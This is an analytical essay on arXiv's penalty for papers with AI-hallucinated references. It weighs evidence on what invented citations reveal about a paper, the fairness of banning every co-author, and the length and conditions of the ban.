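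Ambrogioni's objection, in the posts that Wilkins quoted, was mainly a defence of "more harmless copy pasting editing mistakes", not of false citations. He argued that papers are long and that even a good one may have a bad paste somewhere in its supplementary material. He is largely right about a leftover offer to revise a summary. It proves that the authors used AI and that nobody proofread the passage, so the second and third steps are more certain than they are for an invented reference. But the last step is weaker, because a stray sentence in an appendix needn't affect any result. His defence doesn't cover a leftover instruction to put in the real numbers, which puts the table itself in doubt. It also doesn't cover most invented references, because a pasting mistake doesn't create a plausible title with plausible authors.

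The number of invented references matters as well. Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn papers, described an article in which 12 of the 14 references didn't exist. The librarian who found this said she could see how "one or two may slip through the net", but called 12 preposterous. Topaz and colleagues found a paper on a surgical technique in which 18 of 30 references were fake. Hardly anyone would trust the rest of these articles. But 91% of the papers in their audit had only one or two fabricated references, and Yin and colleagues found that most of the growth was in papers where a small share of the references was bad. Dietterich's inference therefore has to hold for a paper with one invented reference among dozens of real ones.

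Some of the evidence supports him. Yin and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in them were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. This is the best evidence that a paper with invented references is more likely to be bad. Yet Yin and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated references get past moderation, which is possible because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects. Moderators don't referee papers, so their approval doesn't show that the science is sound.

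The two sides may be judging from different papers. In a post reproduced by the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Sigurðsson told critics, "you don't see the stuff we reject", and called some of it "really really egregious". Invented references will seem like a sign of junk to someone who spends the day reading rejected manuscripts, but like bad luck to a researcher whose colleague got into trouble because of a formatting tool.

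Publishers' experience is closer to arXiv's. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented how an invented reference arose and shown that the rest of the paper was reliable, but that such references more often reflect broader problems with the content. Vainker told Grove that invented references usually mean an LLM wrote much of the paper, which is otherwise difficult to prove. He may be right about the education articles he has examined, but arXiv allows authors to draft with AI, so LLM-written text alone wouldn't discredit a preprint.

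İlter's corrected audit offers a little more support. Two of the 50 surveys contained 11 of the 13 invented references. One of those two also had the most wrong identifiers in the sample, and the other had the most references that only partly matched a real work. Careless referencing is evidently concentrated in certain papers, although two papers are a very small basis for a generalisation, and İlter didn't examine whether there was similar carelessness in their substance.

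Other findings count against Dietterich's view. Russinovich and colleagues found likely hallucinated references even in award-winning papers. Sakai and colleagues argue that the affected papers in their study had been accepted for their substantive contributions, though they didn't assess the papers' quality. Yin and colleagues found the highest rates of invented references in the bottom tenth of biomedical journals by impact and the lowest in the top tenth, but no consistent pattern in between. If invented references reliably indicated weak research, one would expect them to become steadily rarer as journal impact rose.

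Inexperienced authors are the most affected. On arXiv, last authors whose papers had hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors with comparable papers, and about a third had published none. Hallucinated references were also more common in papers by a single author or a small team than in those by large teams. Inexperience may well lead to other mistakes, which would support Dietterich. But newcomers also know the literature less well, so they are less likely to notice an invented title, which doesn't mean they were careless with their experiments. More worryingly, by 2025 the authors with hallucinated references had caught up with the comparison group in the number of papers they produced.

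Skipping the check is also too common to be a sign that a researcher is untrustworthy. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copy formatted references without checking them. Most of them will never be caught, because the entries they copy happen to be real.

None of these audits re-ran experiments or checked proofs to see whether papers with invented references contain more false results than similar papers without them. There is therefore no direct evidence yet that the rest of such a paper is probably wrong, and "can't trust anything" is an exaggeration. Dietterich's more modest claim is well founded. An invented reference shows that at least one part of the paper reached the public without a proper check, so readers are right to look harder at the rest. The British Educational Research Association, which had recently removed 19 papers from its journals, similarly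 told Grove that a paper with suspected hallucinated references requires "further scrutiny", particularly when there are many of them.

### Whether the errors do any damage

Miller had a separate argument for treating invented references lightly. He told Grove that they are "so obviously wrong that they don't damage the literature", and that it is much worse to cite a real paper for something it doesn't say.

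Invented references can look real. Naddaf and Quill examine one that an AI model produced for a study on mental health. Its first author is a real researcher on the subject, the co-authors have published with her, and the volume and page numbers are plausible for the journal. The DOI begins correctly but leads nowhere. Reviewers evidently miss such references. Yin and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to publication, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the journal version.

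Invented references can also spread. Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, said in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) that other papers were already citing some of the fake works, and that some had appeared in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. At the time of the audit, publishers had not acted on 98.4% of the affected papers.

Miller's argument about miscitation is stronger. Yin and colleagues agree that miscitation is more common than invention and harder to detect. Readers who look for an invented paper will eventually discover that it doesn't exist, but if they find a real one, they may assume it supports the claim. This is a reason to worry more about miscitation, but it doesn't make invention less serious. It is also awkward for arXiv, which has chosen to penalise the fault that is easiest to prove, though not necessarily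 the one that misleads readers most.

### How cheap checking has become

Dietterich's inference depends on the check being simple, because an author who skips a difficult check may be short of time rather than careless. Sanders told Grove that checking references is "so easy nowadays", and a commenter on Hullman's post said that pasting a title into Google Scholar was "not a big ask".

Tay ran 100 references through a checker, which raised seven false alarms. It was one of many free or paid services, several of which researchers can run on their own computers. The three worst false alarms involved references without a DOI, which left the program with only a title to search for, and in one case the title "Cite Unseen" had lost its first word. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' study had 39 references, so at Tay's rate its authors would have two or three false alarms to clear, which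 somebody who knows the sources could do in a few minutes. Russinovich and colleagues scanned a whole conference and put the cost of automatic checking at about four cents a paper.

But Tay's sample contained no invented references, so his test could measure false alarms but not how many fakes the checker would miss. In İlter's results, nine of the 13 invented references recombined real works, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of those nine. Somebody had to read the entries to find the other seven.

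Authors have little excuse for skipping a basic check, which takes little effort. A more reliable one means opening each source, which they should have done anyway. An outsider checking thousands of papers has a much harder job. Easy checking will also make a clean reference list less informative, because a careless author can run the list through a program, delete whatever it flags, and submit a paper that is no more trustworthy than before.

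### Miller's prediction

Miller told Grove in June 2026, "Hallucinated references won't be a thing in a few years, even months."

The tools have improved. *AI-assisted peer review*, a review article, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and its successor, GPT-4, fabricated 18%. Tools that search for papers before citing them do better still. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a comparison of AI answers to questions about children's surgery, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical tool. They judged 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 to be fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but most of its 40 citations were vague mentions of guidelines. Newer models have since replaced these chatbots, so Miller's optimism about the technology is reasonable.

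The published record had not improved by the time he spoke. Yin and colleagues found hallucinated references still rising in 2025, even though models with better reasoning and search were already available. Topaz and colleagues found a higher rate in early 2026 than in any earlier period. Better tools reduce errors per reference, but more people are using AI to write more papers, and some use old or free models. Papers also take months to appear, so any improvement since the spring would barely show in these audits.

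Two problems would remain even if models stopped inventing references. Invented works are already entering the databases that search tools rely on, and Tay warns that a tool can't protect its users from a false record in its own index. Even a tool that retrieves only real papers can misreport their contents. By Miller's ranking, that is the worse fault, and arXiv's moderators would find it much harder to prove.

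## Whether every co-author should be penalised

An invented reference in a paper shows that nobody checked it properly, but not who added it. If the paper has eight authors, probably only one of them did, yet arXiv's ban can still apply to all eight.

### The argument from control

The objection is that many co-authors cannot check every part of the papers they sign, so a ban on every author will punish some people who did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the error. It depends on the moral premise that it is wrong to punish people for something they could not control, which Coelho thinks is true even when the thing itself is bad.

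In the reply that Wilkins quoted, Miller gave the example of a citation in a language that one author doesn't know. An economist and a historian might write about the rice trade in eighteenth-century Osaka, and the historian might cite a monograph in Japanese. The economist can't judge whether the monograph supports the claim, and she wanted a historian on the paper because she couldn't do that part herself.

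Coelho wrote that in some fields a paper represents less than a year of one person's work and has two or three authors who all know it intimately. In others it can represent more than ten years of work and have 20 or 30 authors, several of whom were not even active at the same time. Some of them couldn't judge the whole paper even in principle, because they collaborate to share expertise as well as workload. Someone who ran a sequencing machine in the project's second year may have moved to a job in another country by the time a colleague writes the introduction.

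Small teams have a similar problem. Miller told Grove that economics papers pass between their authors several times, and errors can creep in on the way. An author who checked the references in the fifth draft may not know what a colleague pasted into the sixth.

### Answerable, at fault, liable

Suppose the economist approves a clean draft. The night before submission, the historian asks a chatbot to tidy the references, and it adds a book that doesn't exist. The economist is answerable for the paper, so if a reader writes to her about the book, she has to respond and help correct the error. But she is not at fault, because she read the draft with reasonable care. Whether she is liable to a penalty depends on the rule arXiv adopts. Rules can make people liable without fault, as when a car's owner has to pay a parking fine that a friend incurred.

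Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, draw a similar line. They distinguish being responsible, which means being at fault, from being held responsible, which can happen for other reasons, such as a contract or a law. They argue that institutions should hold co-authors responsible for misconduct only if they took part in it, encouraged it, or knew or suspected and did nothing. On their account, every author has to watch for warning signs, such as results that look too good, but nobody has to check a colleague's work without a reason to suspect it.

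They were writing about fraud, and a colleague who fabricates measurements hides the fact. An invented reference, however, is in the reference list, where any author who opens the final version can see it. A co-author who never looked therefore has a weaker excuse than one whom a forger deceived. Helgesson and Eriksson hold that people deserve blame only if they acted intentionally or recklessly, and signing a paper without reading it is arguably reckless. The economist did read the paper, but a day too early to see the invented reference.

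Dietterich's thread sets the threshold at incontrovertible evidence that "the authors" did not check an LLM's output. An invented reference may prove that the team failed to check, but not that any particular member did, since one co-author may have checked the list before another changed it. arXiv therefore requires almost no proof against each co-author, despite requiring very strong proof against the paper.

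### What other authorship rules require

Under the wording arXiv has used since 2023, authors "each individually take full responsibility" for everything in a paper. Some researchers believe that medical journals ask for the same thing, because of criteria from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four conditions that every author should meet:

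- a substantial contribution to the research;
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically;
- final approval of the published version;
- agreement to be "accountable for all aspects of the work".

The last condition goes on to make authors accountable for ensuring that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about the work's accuracy or integrity. Helgesson and Eriksson remark that people get the stronger meaning only if they stop reading halfway through the sentence. On their interpretation, an author has to help find out what went wrong. This fits the rest of the text, which also requires authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part. That would be odd if everyone were equally responsible for all of it.

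ICMJE's rules still do little to excuse an author who never looked at the references. Every author has to approve the final version, and anyone using AI should carefully review what it produces. But ICMJE also protects junior authors in a way that arXiv doesn't, by saying that anyone who made a substantial contribution should have the opportunity to take part in drafting and final approval. Under that rule, neuralreckoning's student, who had no power over the final version, could at least complain that senior colleagues had broken the rules. arXiv requires the submitter to get co-authors' consent, but a student can consent to a submission without seeing its final text.

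Other bodies do favour joint responsibility. Helgesson and Eriksson cite a position statement supported by the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, and a code of conduct from the federation of European academies. Both make all authors responsible for the whole paper unless the paper says otherwise. arXiv's policy has no such exception. If a paper stated that the historian alone had compiled the references, the economist could use that statement as a defence under the European code, but apparently not under arXiv's policy.

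Many journals already ask for statements of who did what. *Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams* (Hussinger and Pellens, 2019) reports that 11 of the 15 top multidisciplinary journals required them. For arXiv's purposes, a statement would need to name whoever checked the final reference list, because knowing who wrote the first draft doesn't establish who added a source to a later one.

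A guarantor is a single author who vouches for the entire paper. *Authorship Matrix*, a proposal for measuring authors' contributions, would have every multi-author paper name one, usually the senior researcher who started the project and secured the funding, with exceptions for large multidisciplinary teams. Helgesson and Eriksson doubt that anyone can do this in a large collaboration, since the leader lacks the specialists' skills and checking all their work would make collaborating far too laborious. This is a good objection to having one person guarantee the science, but it is a poor one when applied to the reference list, because checking whether 40 works exist takes patience and hardly any specialist knowledge.

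### Credit and blame

Gehlbach and Calliope both defended joint responsibility on the grounds that people who sign a paper claim it as theirs. It would be strange to take credit for the paper at a job interview and then disown it when a reader finds a fake source. This is a convincing argument for holding every co-author answerable, but it supports an equal penalty only if they also share the credit equally.

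In the fields Coelho has in mind, not every co-author claims credit for the whole paper. Hussinger and Pellens describe the convention in biomedicine, where the first author gets the most credit, the last author gets credit for directing the work, and the authors in the middle get the least. Colleagues reading the list know that the fourteenth of 25 authors isn't claiming the whole paper. The argument from shared credit works better in mathematics, where authors usually appear in alphabetical order and nobody can tell from the list who did more.

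### A reason to check

A second defence is that joint responsibility gives everyone a reason to check. If only the person who pasted in the reference risks a ban, the others can skip checking without risk to themselves. Helgesson and Eriksson mention that the eight researchers with the most retractions had more than 320 other authors on their problematic papers, and grant that a threat to everyone might make people choose collaborators more carefully. But they think the burden of proof is on those who favour penalising everyone, because it treats innocent people as guilty. It could also provoke bad behaviour among researchers who feel wronged, and discourage them from working with anyone new. The effect of arXiv's ban on any of this is unknown.

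Miller objected that some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour and yet, he told Grove, "we're expecting every author to check every citation or risk a publishing ban". That overstates what a team has to do. If one careful person checks the final reference list, the paper has no invented references and no author risks a ban over them. In a team of twenty, the other nineteen only have to ask who checked the list and whether anyone has changed it since.

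Asking co-authors about possible AI errors takes little effort, but large teams are bad at it because each member can assume that somebody else has asked. A junior author who does ask may get a brusque answer. The threat of a ban gives that author a reason to insist on a better answer but no power to get one.

### Checking that a work exists

In Miller's example, the economist can't judge what the Japanese monograph argues, but she can look it up in a library catalogue or ask the historian for a photograph of the title page. arXiv's ban for hallucinated references depends on whether the cited work exists, and checking that rarely takes expertise in its subject. Anyone who reads the page will see the chatbot remarks that Dietterich listed.

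4 gravitons wonders why authors still write references as free text. The blogger would prefer a system that automatically links nearly every citation to a real paper and produces an error message when it can't. Co-authors would then have little left to check.

Coelho is right that some authors can't judge everything in a paper, but they don't need to in order to avoid this ban. Searching for a reference is least reliable for the sort of source Miller mentioned. Yin and colleagues report that non-English journals are among the sources that cause false alarms in automatic checks, so a failed search for a Japanese monograph is weaker evidence of a fake reference than a failed search for a recent paper in English. Some legitimate sources aren't in any database, such as the unpublished manuscripts and personal communications that 4 gravitons has cited. A quick search will also miss the error when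 a reference attaches false authors to a real title.

A bigger difficulty is that errors can enter a paper after a co-author has checked it. The economist had already met every requirement in this reply when the false entry appeared, and she could have protected herself only by checking again after the last edit. In a team of twenty, either all twenty must check the finished file or nineteen must trust the person who submits it. Joint responsibility therefore still penalises some blameless people, including authors who approved a clean draft, authors who left the project years earlier, and students who asked to see the final version and didn't get it.

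### A hypothetical team

A simple calculation shows how the risk to such people could grow with the size of the team. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that each author independently has a 1% chance of adding an invented reference to a paper, and that arXiv catches every case and bans everyone who signed. A careful author escapes only if none of the others makes the mistake. If *p* is the chance for each author and *n* is the number of authors, her risk of a ban through other people is

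1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

Suppose an author makes no errors that would trigger a ban, but each of her co-authors independently has a 1% chance of making one. If arXiv bans every co-author, her risk of a ban is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 4%, on a paper with five authors, and 1 − 0.99^19, or about 17%, on a paper with twenty. If arXiv banned only the author at fault, her risk would be zero in both cases.

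The real risks are almost certainly much smaller. In the hypothetical team of twenty, 18% of papers would contain an invented reference, but *GhostCite* (2026), a large audit of citations, reports at least one invalid citation in 1.07% of papers. If that rate applied to teams of every size and each author was equally likely to have introduced the error, the careful author's risk would be about 0.9% in a team of five and 1% in a team of twenty, so team size would hardly matter. Sakai and colleagues report more than twice the *GhostCite* rate in language processing.

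The assumption of independence is doubtful too. It implies that every additional author brings another chance of error, whereas Yin and colleagues found that the rate of hallucinated references falls sharply as teams get larger. Perhaps only one or two people handle the references regardless of team size, or large teams have more members who would notice a fake. Yin and colleagues measured the share of references that were hallucinated, which doesn't directly show a co-author's risk, but their result suggests the opposite of the hypothetical example.

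arXiv also doesn't catch every case. Yin and colleagues think moderation stops roughly one in five hallucinated references. If arXiv caught the same share of affected papers, the 4% in the example would fall below 1%, and the 17% to about 3.5%.

So Coelho's large teams are probably not as dangerous as the simple calculation suggests. But the calculation does show why a joint ban bothers people. A researcher can check her own work perfectly and still be banned because of her colleagues' habits.

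### Whom else arXiv could ban

arXiv doesn't always treat authors as a group. When Boboris announced the limit of two new papers a month in October 2026, it applied to submitters. The cosmologist who blogs as telescoper (2026) pointed out that this leaves the other authors free, and expected large collaborations to get around the limit by having different members submit.

Banning only the submitter would be easy, because arXiv always knows who uploaded a paper. It would also be somewhat fair, since the submitter is normally the last person who can look at the file. But uploading is often a clerical job that a supervisor gives to a student. Teams could also evade a submitter-only ban in the way telescoper expects them to evade the monthly limit, and they might even have the member with the least to lose upload the paper.

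Hussinger and Pellens give some evidence of which authors are usually at fault. They studied 80 misconduct cases from the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates fraud in federally funded health research and names the person responsible. The cases involved 184 papers with 951 authors, counting a person once for each paper. First authors made up 65% of the guilty but 8% of the innocent. Authors in the middle of the list, other than second authors, made up 9% of the guilty and 55% of the innocent.

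Their percentages allow a rough estimate of how three rules would have worked in these cases. The corresponding author is the closest equivalent to arXiv's submitter.

| Who is penalised | Guilty authors penalised | Innocent authors penalised |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every author | 184 | 767 |
| First author | about 120 | about 60 |
| Corresponding author | about 83 | about 92 |

In a sample of biomedical fraud cases, where the median paper had four authors, penalising every author would have punished about four innocent people for each guilty one. Hussinger and Pellens favour making first authors accountable, and argue that this would be very likely to catch the culprit. That seems overstated, since it would have missed about a third of culprits. Penalising the corresponding author would have been worse, punishing more innocent people than guilty ones. Responsibility for careless citing may be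 distributed differently among authors, and author order means little in fields that list names alphabetically.

Banning only the author at fault would be fairest, but arXiv would have to find out who it was. Hussinger and Pellens cite an estimate of more than $500,000 for a single misconduct investigation. Tracing who added a reference should cost far less, because shared writing software often records who made each change. Still, arXiv would have to request the record, read it, and decide between colleagues who blamed each other.

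Helgesson and Eriksson discuss a compromise in which every co-author is liable unless there is proof of who was at fault. Guilty authors couldn't escape by accusing one another, innocent ones could clear themselves, and teams would have a reason to keep records. But Helgesson and Eriksson object that it would still punish people who are innocent but can't prove it, and that it reverses the presumption of innocence. A professor could also press a student to confess to the professor's mistake.

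The compromise works better for invented references than for fraud, because the proof is often simple. The economist could produce the draft she approved, which had no invented references, and the historian's later version. arXiv would have to read some emails in disputed cases, but it would spare at least some of the co-authors with the best claim to be blameless.

### Names added without consent

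Alex Kontorovich asked how arXiv can tell whether authors agreed to be listed, and then asked about a stranger using his name. The Decoder reported that other researchers were also worried about abuse through falsely listed co-authors. Someone could in theory get a rival banned by putting the rival's name on a bad paper.

Sigurðsson's exception for people who never agreed to be listed covers this case, so Kontorovich should in principle not be penalised. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July 2026 that adding an author without their knowledge is "a major academic misconduct" and that arXiv would generally refer such cases to the relevant academic institutions.

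It is less clear how he would prove that he hadn't consented. arXiv makes the submitter responsible for getting everyone's consent, according to its help page *Authority Records*. It encourages co-authors to register as authors of the paper, using a password from the submitter, but doesn't require it. A registered co-author could hardly deny having known about the paper, but a missing registration wouldn't prove a lack of consent, since many genuine co-authors presumably never register.

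According to the same page, arXiv will not adjudicate authorship disputes. It refers people to the submitting author's institution and will consider acting once an official there sends it the findings. Someone whose name a stranger has forged can report it to arXiv directly, but arXiv warns against using such a report as an "authorship dispute by proxy". Forgery and a dispute over consent can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, and the referral doesn't work if the submitter has no institution.

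Kontorovich also raised the reverse case, in which he really did write the paper with somebody else, who submitted it and got banned. He would then have an obvious motive to deny having agreed. Felipe Herrera's suggestion of a confirmation step would deal with both cases. arXiv could build on its existing password system by asking each co-author to confirm before a paper appears. This would delay papers, particularly those by large teams with members who don't answer their email. It also wouldn't protect a co-author who agreed to a clean draft, unless the confirmation was tied to the final file.

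### Supervisors with many students

A supervisor may co-author far more papers than any student does. Suppose a professor co-authors ten papers a year with students, and each has a 1% chance of containing an invented reference. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%, in a year and about 40% over five years.

Sympathy for the professor should have limits. ICMJE doesn't accept general supervision of a research group as sufficient for authorship, so a professor who did nothing else shouldn't be on the paper. A professor who did contribute usually has power, and Coelho thinks responsibility should follow power. Professors can make every student run the references through a checker before submission and refuse to sign until they have, but students can't impose the same routine on a professor. Helgesson and Eriksson also think supervising a doctoral student brings its own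 responsibilities, and they list implausibly high output from a student as one sign that should prompt a closer look.

But a ban on the professor might hurt other people. Neither Dietterich's thread nor Sigurðsson's answers make clear whether a banned researcher may appear on a preprint submitted by somebody else. Coelho assumed that the restrictions would apply to co-authors as well as submitters. If so, one student's invented reference could keep nine other students, who were not co-authors of the offending paper, from posting their work with the same professor. Otherwise, the ban is much milder for anyone with a colleague willing to upload papers for them.

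### Collaborations of thousands, and ordinary teams

Sigurðsson said that arXiv would not suspend a whole collaboration of thousands. Under the procedure he described, the collaboration would identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and impose the main penalty. arXiv would flag that person's later submissions for close inspection and might also suspend the person. He said that in several cases, members had submitted papers without going through their collaboration's internal process, or outsiders had added a whole collaboration as co-authors without telling it.

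This is a sensible answer, but it covers only papers that bypassed internal review. A collaboration could clear a paper properly and still miss an invented reference, and then there would be no rogue member to identify. Sigurðsson didn't say what arXiv would do in that case.

His answer also concedes much to the critics. arXiv accepts that thousands of people can sign a paper without all deserving a penalty, and that a team can sometimes work out for itself who was at fault. Both points also apply to Coelho's 20 or 30 authors. A large physics collaboration has a formal review process, which makes it easier to find whoever ignored it. A life-science team of 25 may have none, but that hardly justifies banning all 25 without first asking the team for evidence.

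For ordinary teams, Sigurðsson said only that arXiv "typically" holds all co-authors jointly responsible, in CERN Courier's paraphrase. That leaves room for exceptions, and moderators may well be lenient, but authors can't plan on it. They don't know how large a team has to be before arXiv stops treating its members alike, or whether one author's confession would spare the others a penalty. The economist could base an appeal on the draft she approved, but arXiv hasn't said whether that would count.

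## Whether the penalty is too harsh

Ambrogioni and Miller thought the announced penalty far too heavy for pasting in an invented reference, while others thought it light. A first offence is enough for a one-year ban, after which the author may have to get papers through peer review before arXiv will post them. Some parts of the penalty are harsher than others, and how much each one hurts depends on whether the author is a doctoral student, a professor or the customer of a paper mill.

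### A ban for a first offence

Times Higher Education reported in May that some scholars thought a year's ban was too harsh for a first offence. Miller later gave Grove an example of an innocent first offence. He had recently lost some use of his dominant hand after a stroke, and he could now see how an author might think they had deleted a flawed citation when the keyboard hadn't registered the keystroke. That author would have checked the reference and found the problem, but the paper would look the same as one nobody had checked.

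A rule that let authors off with a warning the first time would protect careful people far more than careless ones. Take again the professor with ten student papers a year and a 1% risk on each. Over five years, the chance of at least one paper with an invented reference was about 40%, but the chance of two or more is only

1 − 0.99^50 − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49,

or about 9%. By contrast, an author whose papers each have a 50% chance of containing an invented reference is 99% likely to have at least two such papers among the first ten. A second offence is therefore much better evidence of carelessness than a first.

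The case for a one-strike penalty is that arXiv misses most offences. Yin and colleagues estimated that moderation stops roughly one in five hallucinated references. If arXiv caught offending papers at that rate, a habitually careless author would submit five of them, on average, before receiving a penalty. If arXiv gave a warning first, the average would be ten, and it would have posted eight of them. Closer scrutiny after a warning would reduce both numbers, and arXiv already applies it to people who post a large collaboration's paper without clearance.

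A warning would matter most to a doctoral student, who might commit the offence in the first paper they post. A professor has less excuse for not knowing how papers get checked, but also has more papers in which something can go wrong. A two-strike rule would help paper mills, because a mill can sell each paper to new customers with clean records. Even a one-strike rule barely affects the mill, whose name isn't on the paper, but it does penalize each customer.

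### A year without arXiv

A year is a quarter of a four-year doctorate. A student working on language models who can't post for that long may see other people publish the same ideas first, and may have to apply for jobs with recent papers that aren't on arXiv. The student can still submit to journals and conferences, or put the papers on a personal website. But few people will find them on the website, and a date there is weak evidence that the student had the ideas first.

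The same one-year ban takes up little of a professor's career, which lasts perhaps thirty years, and a professor already has readers who will look for the work elsewhere. The ban is still a nuisance, particularly if it also affects papers written with students, but it's unlikely to end the professor's career.

A paper mill's customers may lose even less. According to Nature, mills sell authorship of manuscripts that journals have already accepted, and someone who wants a journal article for their CV doesn't need a preprint as well. However, the researcher Anna Abalkina told Times Higher Education that some people submit papers to preprint servers to increase citations. A ban would at least interrupt that, though the mill could carry on under other names.

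Natalie Khalil's criticism in Nature was that a banned researcher will carry on elsewhere. That is also a good reason not to compare the ban with the death penalty, as Miller did. A year without arXiv can badly hurt a student in a fast-moving field, but the student can still submit to every journal and conference.

### The "lifetime ban"

Ambrogioni's complaint about a "lifetime ban" makes sense only if it refers to the peer-review condition that follows the one-year ban. Wilkins took him to mean a ban "from publishing", which can't be right, since authors meet that condition by getting papers accepted. Joy Buchanan, an economist who had studied ChatGPT's invented citations in 2024, was more exact on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, where she called the condition "essentially a ban for life" from using arXiv for preprints. She wrote that people discussing the policy online had seemed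 happy with a one-year ban, but some became nervous when she pointed this out.

The argument is that an author who may post only accepted papers can't use arXiv to share work before peer review, and that this exclusion is permanent if the condition never ends. Coelho asked in disbelief whether a junior author would never again be a normal co-author on an arXiv preprint.

Calling the penalty a "lifetime ban" would be only a slight exaggeration if the condition were permanent. Dietterich required only acceptance, so a researcher could still post a paper weeks or months before its publication. Posting it on arXiv would also make it free to readers whose libraries don't subscribe to the journal. These benefits matter more to a computer scientist whose conference decides within a few months than to a mathematician whose journal takes over a year.

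The Decoder reported that computer scientists already have to show proof of peer-reviewed acceptance before posting review articles and position papers. But they can still post original research immediately, whereas a researcher under the peer-review condition can't post any paper until it has been accepted.

### How the condition came to have an end

Most descriptions from May gave no end date for the requirement that later submissions first be accepted elsewhere. Dietterich wrote that it applied to "subsequent arXiv submissions". Ars Technica called it a "permanent requirement" the next day, and the technology site The Next Web wrote that it covered "all subsequent submissions". Nature, which interviewed Dietterich, also gave no end date.

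A 22 May post on the blog 4 gravitons seems to be the first description that puts a limit on the journal requirement. It said that after the year an author would be on "a kind of 'probation'" and would have to show that their "next few papers" had been accepted by journals. The post gave no source for this, so it may have been a guess or a generous reading of the thread.

arXiv's own explanation came on 23 July, when CERN Courier published Sigurðsson's remarks that the condition applies "in a number of cases" and typically ends after three peer-reviewed submissions. This is much milder than the thread in two respects, because not everyone has to meet the condition and most of those who do can eventually satisfy it. He also mentioned something the thread didn't, which is that a suspended author apparently has to request reinstatement.

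It is hard to tell whether arXiv had changed the penalty or only clarified it. The word "typically" suggests an existing practice, but no ban imposed after the announcement could end before May 2027. Sigurðsson may have been describing how arXiv had handled earlier suspensions, or how it intended to handle the new ones. arXiv's moderation policy already let it restrict some authors to work published in journals, at its discretion. Most likely, arXiv kept this discretion all along, and Dietterich's thread made the penalty sound automatic and permanent by compressing it into one sentence.

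If so, the July statement corrected arXiv's announcement to match its practice. Critics who spoke of a lifetime ban in May had read the announcement accurately. After July, they could fairly object only that arXiv gave its assurance in a magazine interview and qualified it with "typically" and "in a number of cases", so a suspended author has little to hold arXiv to.

### Three papers

Even with an end, the condition would restrict a careful researcher who publishes rarely for much longer than a colleague who publishes constantly and made the same mistake. A doctoral student with one accepted paper a year would need three years to satisfy the condition after a one-year ban, which adds up to an entire four-year doctorate. A professor with ten accepted papers a year would need less than four months after the ban.

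Paper mills could make the condition even easier to meet, because a person who can buy authorship of one accepted manuscript can buy three. arXiv's only protection is that the journal or conference that accepted the paper must be "reputable", which somebody has to judge.

The condition works best against people who repeatedly submit junk and can't get it accepted anywhere. Sigurðsson seems to have had them in mind when he wrote, in the post that Buchanan reproduced, that arXiv had imposed the additional consequences "largely to throttle that stuff", so that "n00bs and bad actors" would not keep trying ("n00b" is internet slang for a newcomer). A requirement of three accepted papers may well exclude such people permanently, which is presumably the intention.

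But if arXiv mainly wants to stop repeated attempts, it should be less severe with authors who are unlikely to try again. A professor with one bad reference after twenty years of sound papers is a small risk, and so is a student who has admitted a mistake and corrected it. Sigurðsson's exceptions allow arXiv to treat them more gently. arXiv could also lift the condition after a fixed period, even if the author hadn't yet published three papers. This would help authors who publish slowly, but it would also allow people who persistently submit junk to return.

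### Miller's speeding ticket

Miller compared a hallucinated reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit. He argued that a minor fault deserves a minor penalty, whatever its connection to more serious ones. He did think citations were important. As a student he had edited the Stanford Law Review, and he told Grove he used to spend days checking that its citations were right.

Comparing the citation of a non-existent work to driving 3 mph over the limit makes the fault look smaller than it is. The driver is doing slightly too much of something legal and may not notice, whereas citing a non-existent work isn't a matter of degree. A closer comparison would be a driver who lets the car steer itself, doesn't watch the road and happens not to hit anyone. A court might reasonably suspend that driver's licence for a while.

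Miller could have made a better argument from traffic law. In many places drivers collect points for minor offences and lose their licence only when they have too many. A similar system for arXiv would support a warning for a first invented reference and a ban for a repeated one, but it wouldn't support treating every invented reference as trivial.

A colleague quoted by the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (2026) went further than Miller, calling hallucinated references "very much typos" that do not substantively change a paper's conclusions. The comparison is poor, because readers can usually still find the source when a real reference contains a typo. But Spinellis infers from it that if a paper's conclusions would stand without a reference, the author may have included it only because reviewers expect a long list.

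Spinellis would stop requiring such lists and points out that Einstein's paper on special relativity had no references in its 31 pages. On this view, journals and conferences share the blame for careless citing because they reward authors for looking scholarly. This makes a heavy penalty for a single perfunctory reference harder to defend. It doesn't excuse inventing one, since an author with nothing to cite can leave the reference out.

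### Those who want harsher penalties

Stephen Vainker told Grove that a one-year ban was "lenient, if anything". He argued that retractions were enough of a deterrent when everyone in a field knew each other and reputations really mattered, but that many authors may no longer fear getting caught. This is a better argument for catching more people than for banning them longer, because someone who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to care whether the ban lasts one year or two.

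David Sanders wanted retractions as well as bans, but he reserved the word "misconduct" for hallucinated references that are repeated and show "intentionality or recklessness". He said a retraction corrects the literature rather than punishing the author, so an author's innocence is no reason to avoid one. He also rejected the defence that a paper's main conclusions are unaffected, because he thought the authors had destroyed the trust that readers need. People disagree about how much one invented reference discredits a paper. If it does so less than Sanders believes, a published correction would often be enough.

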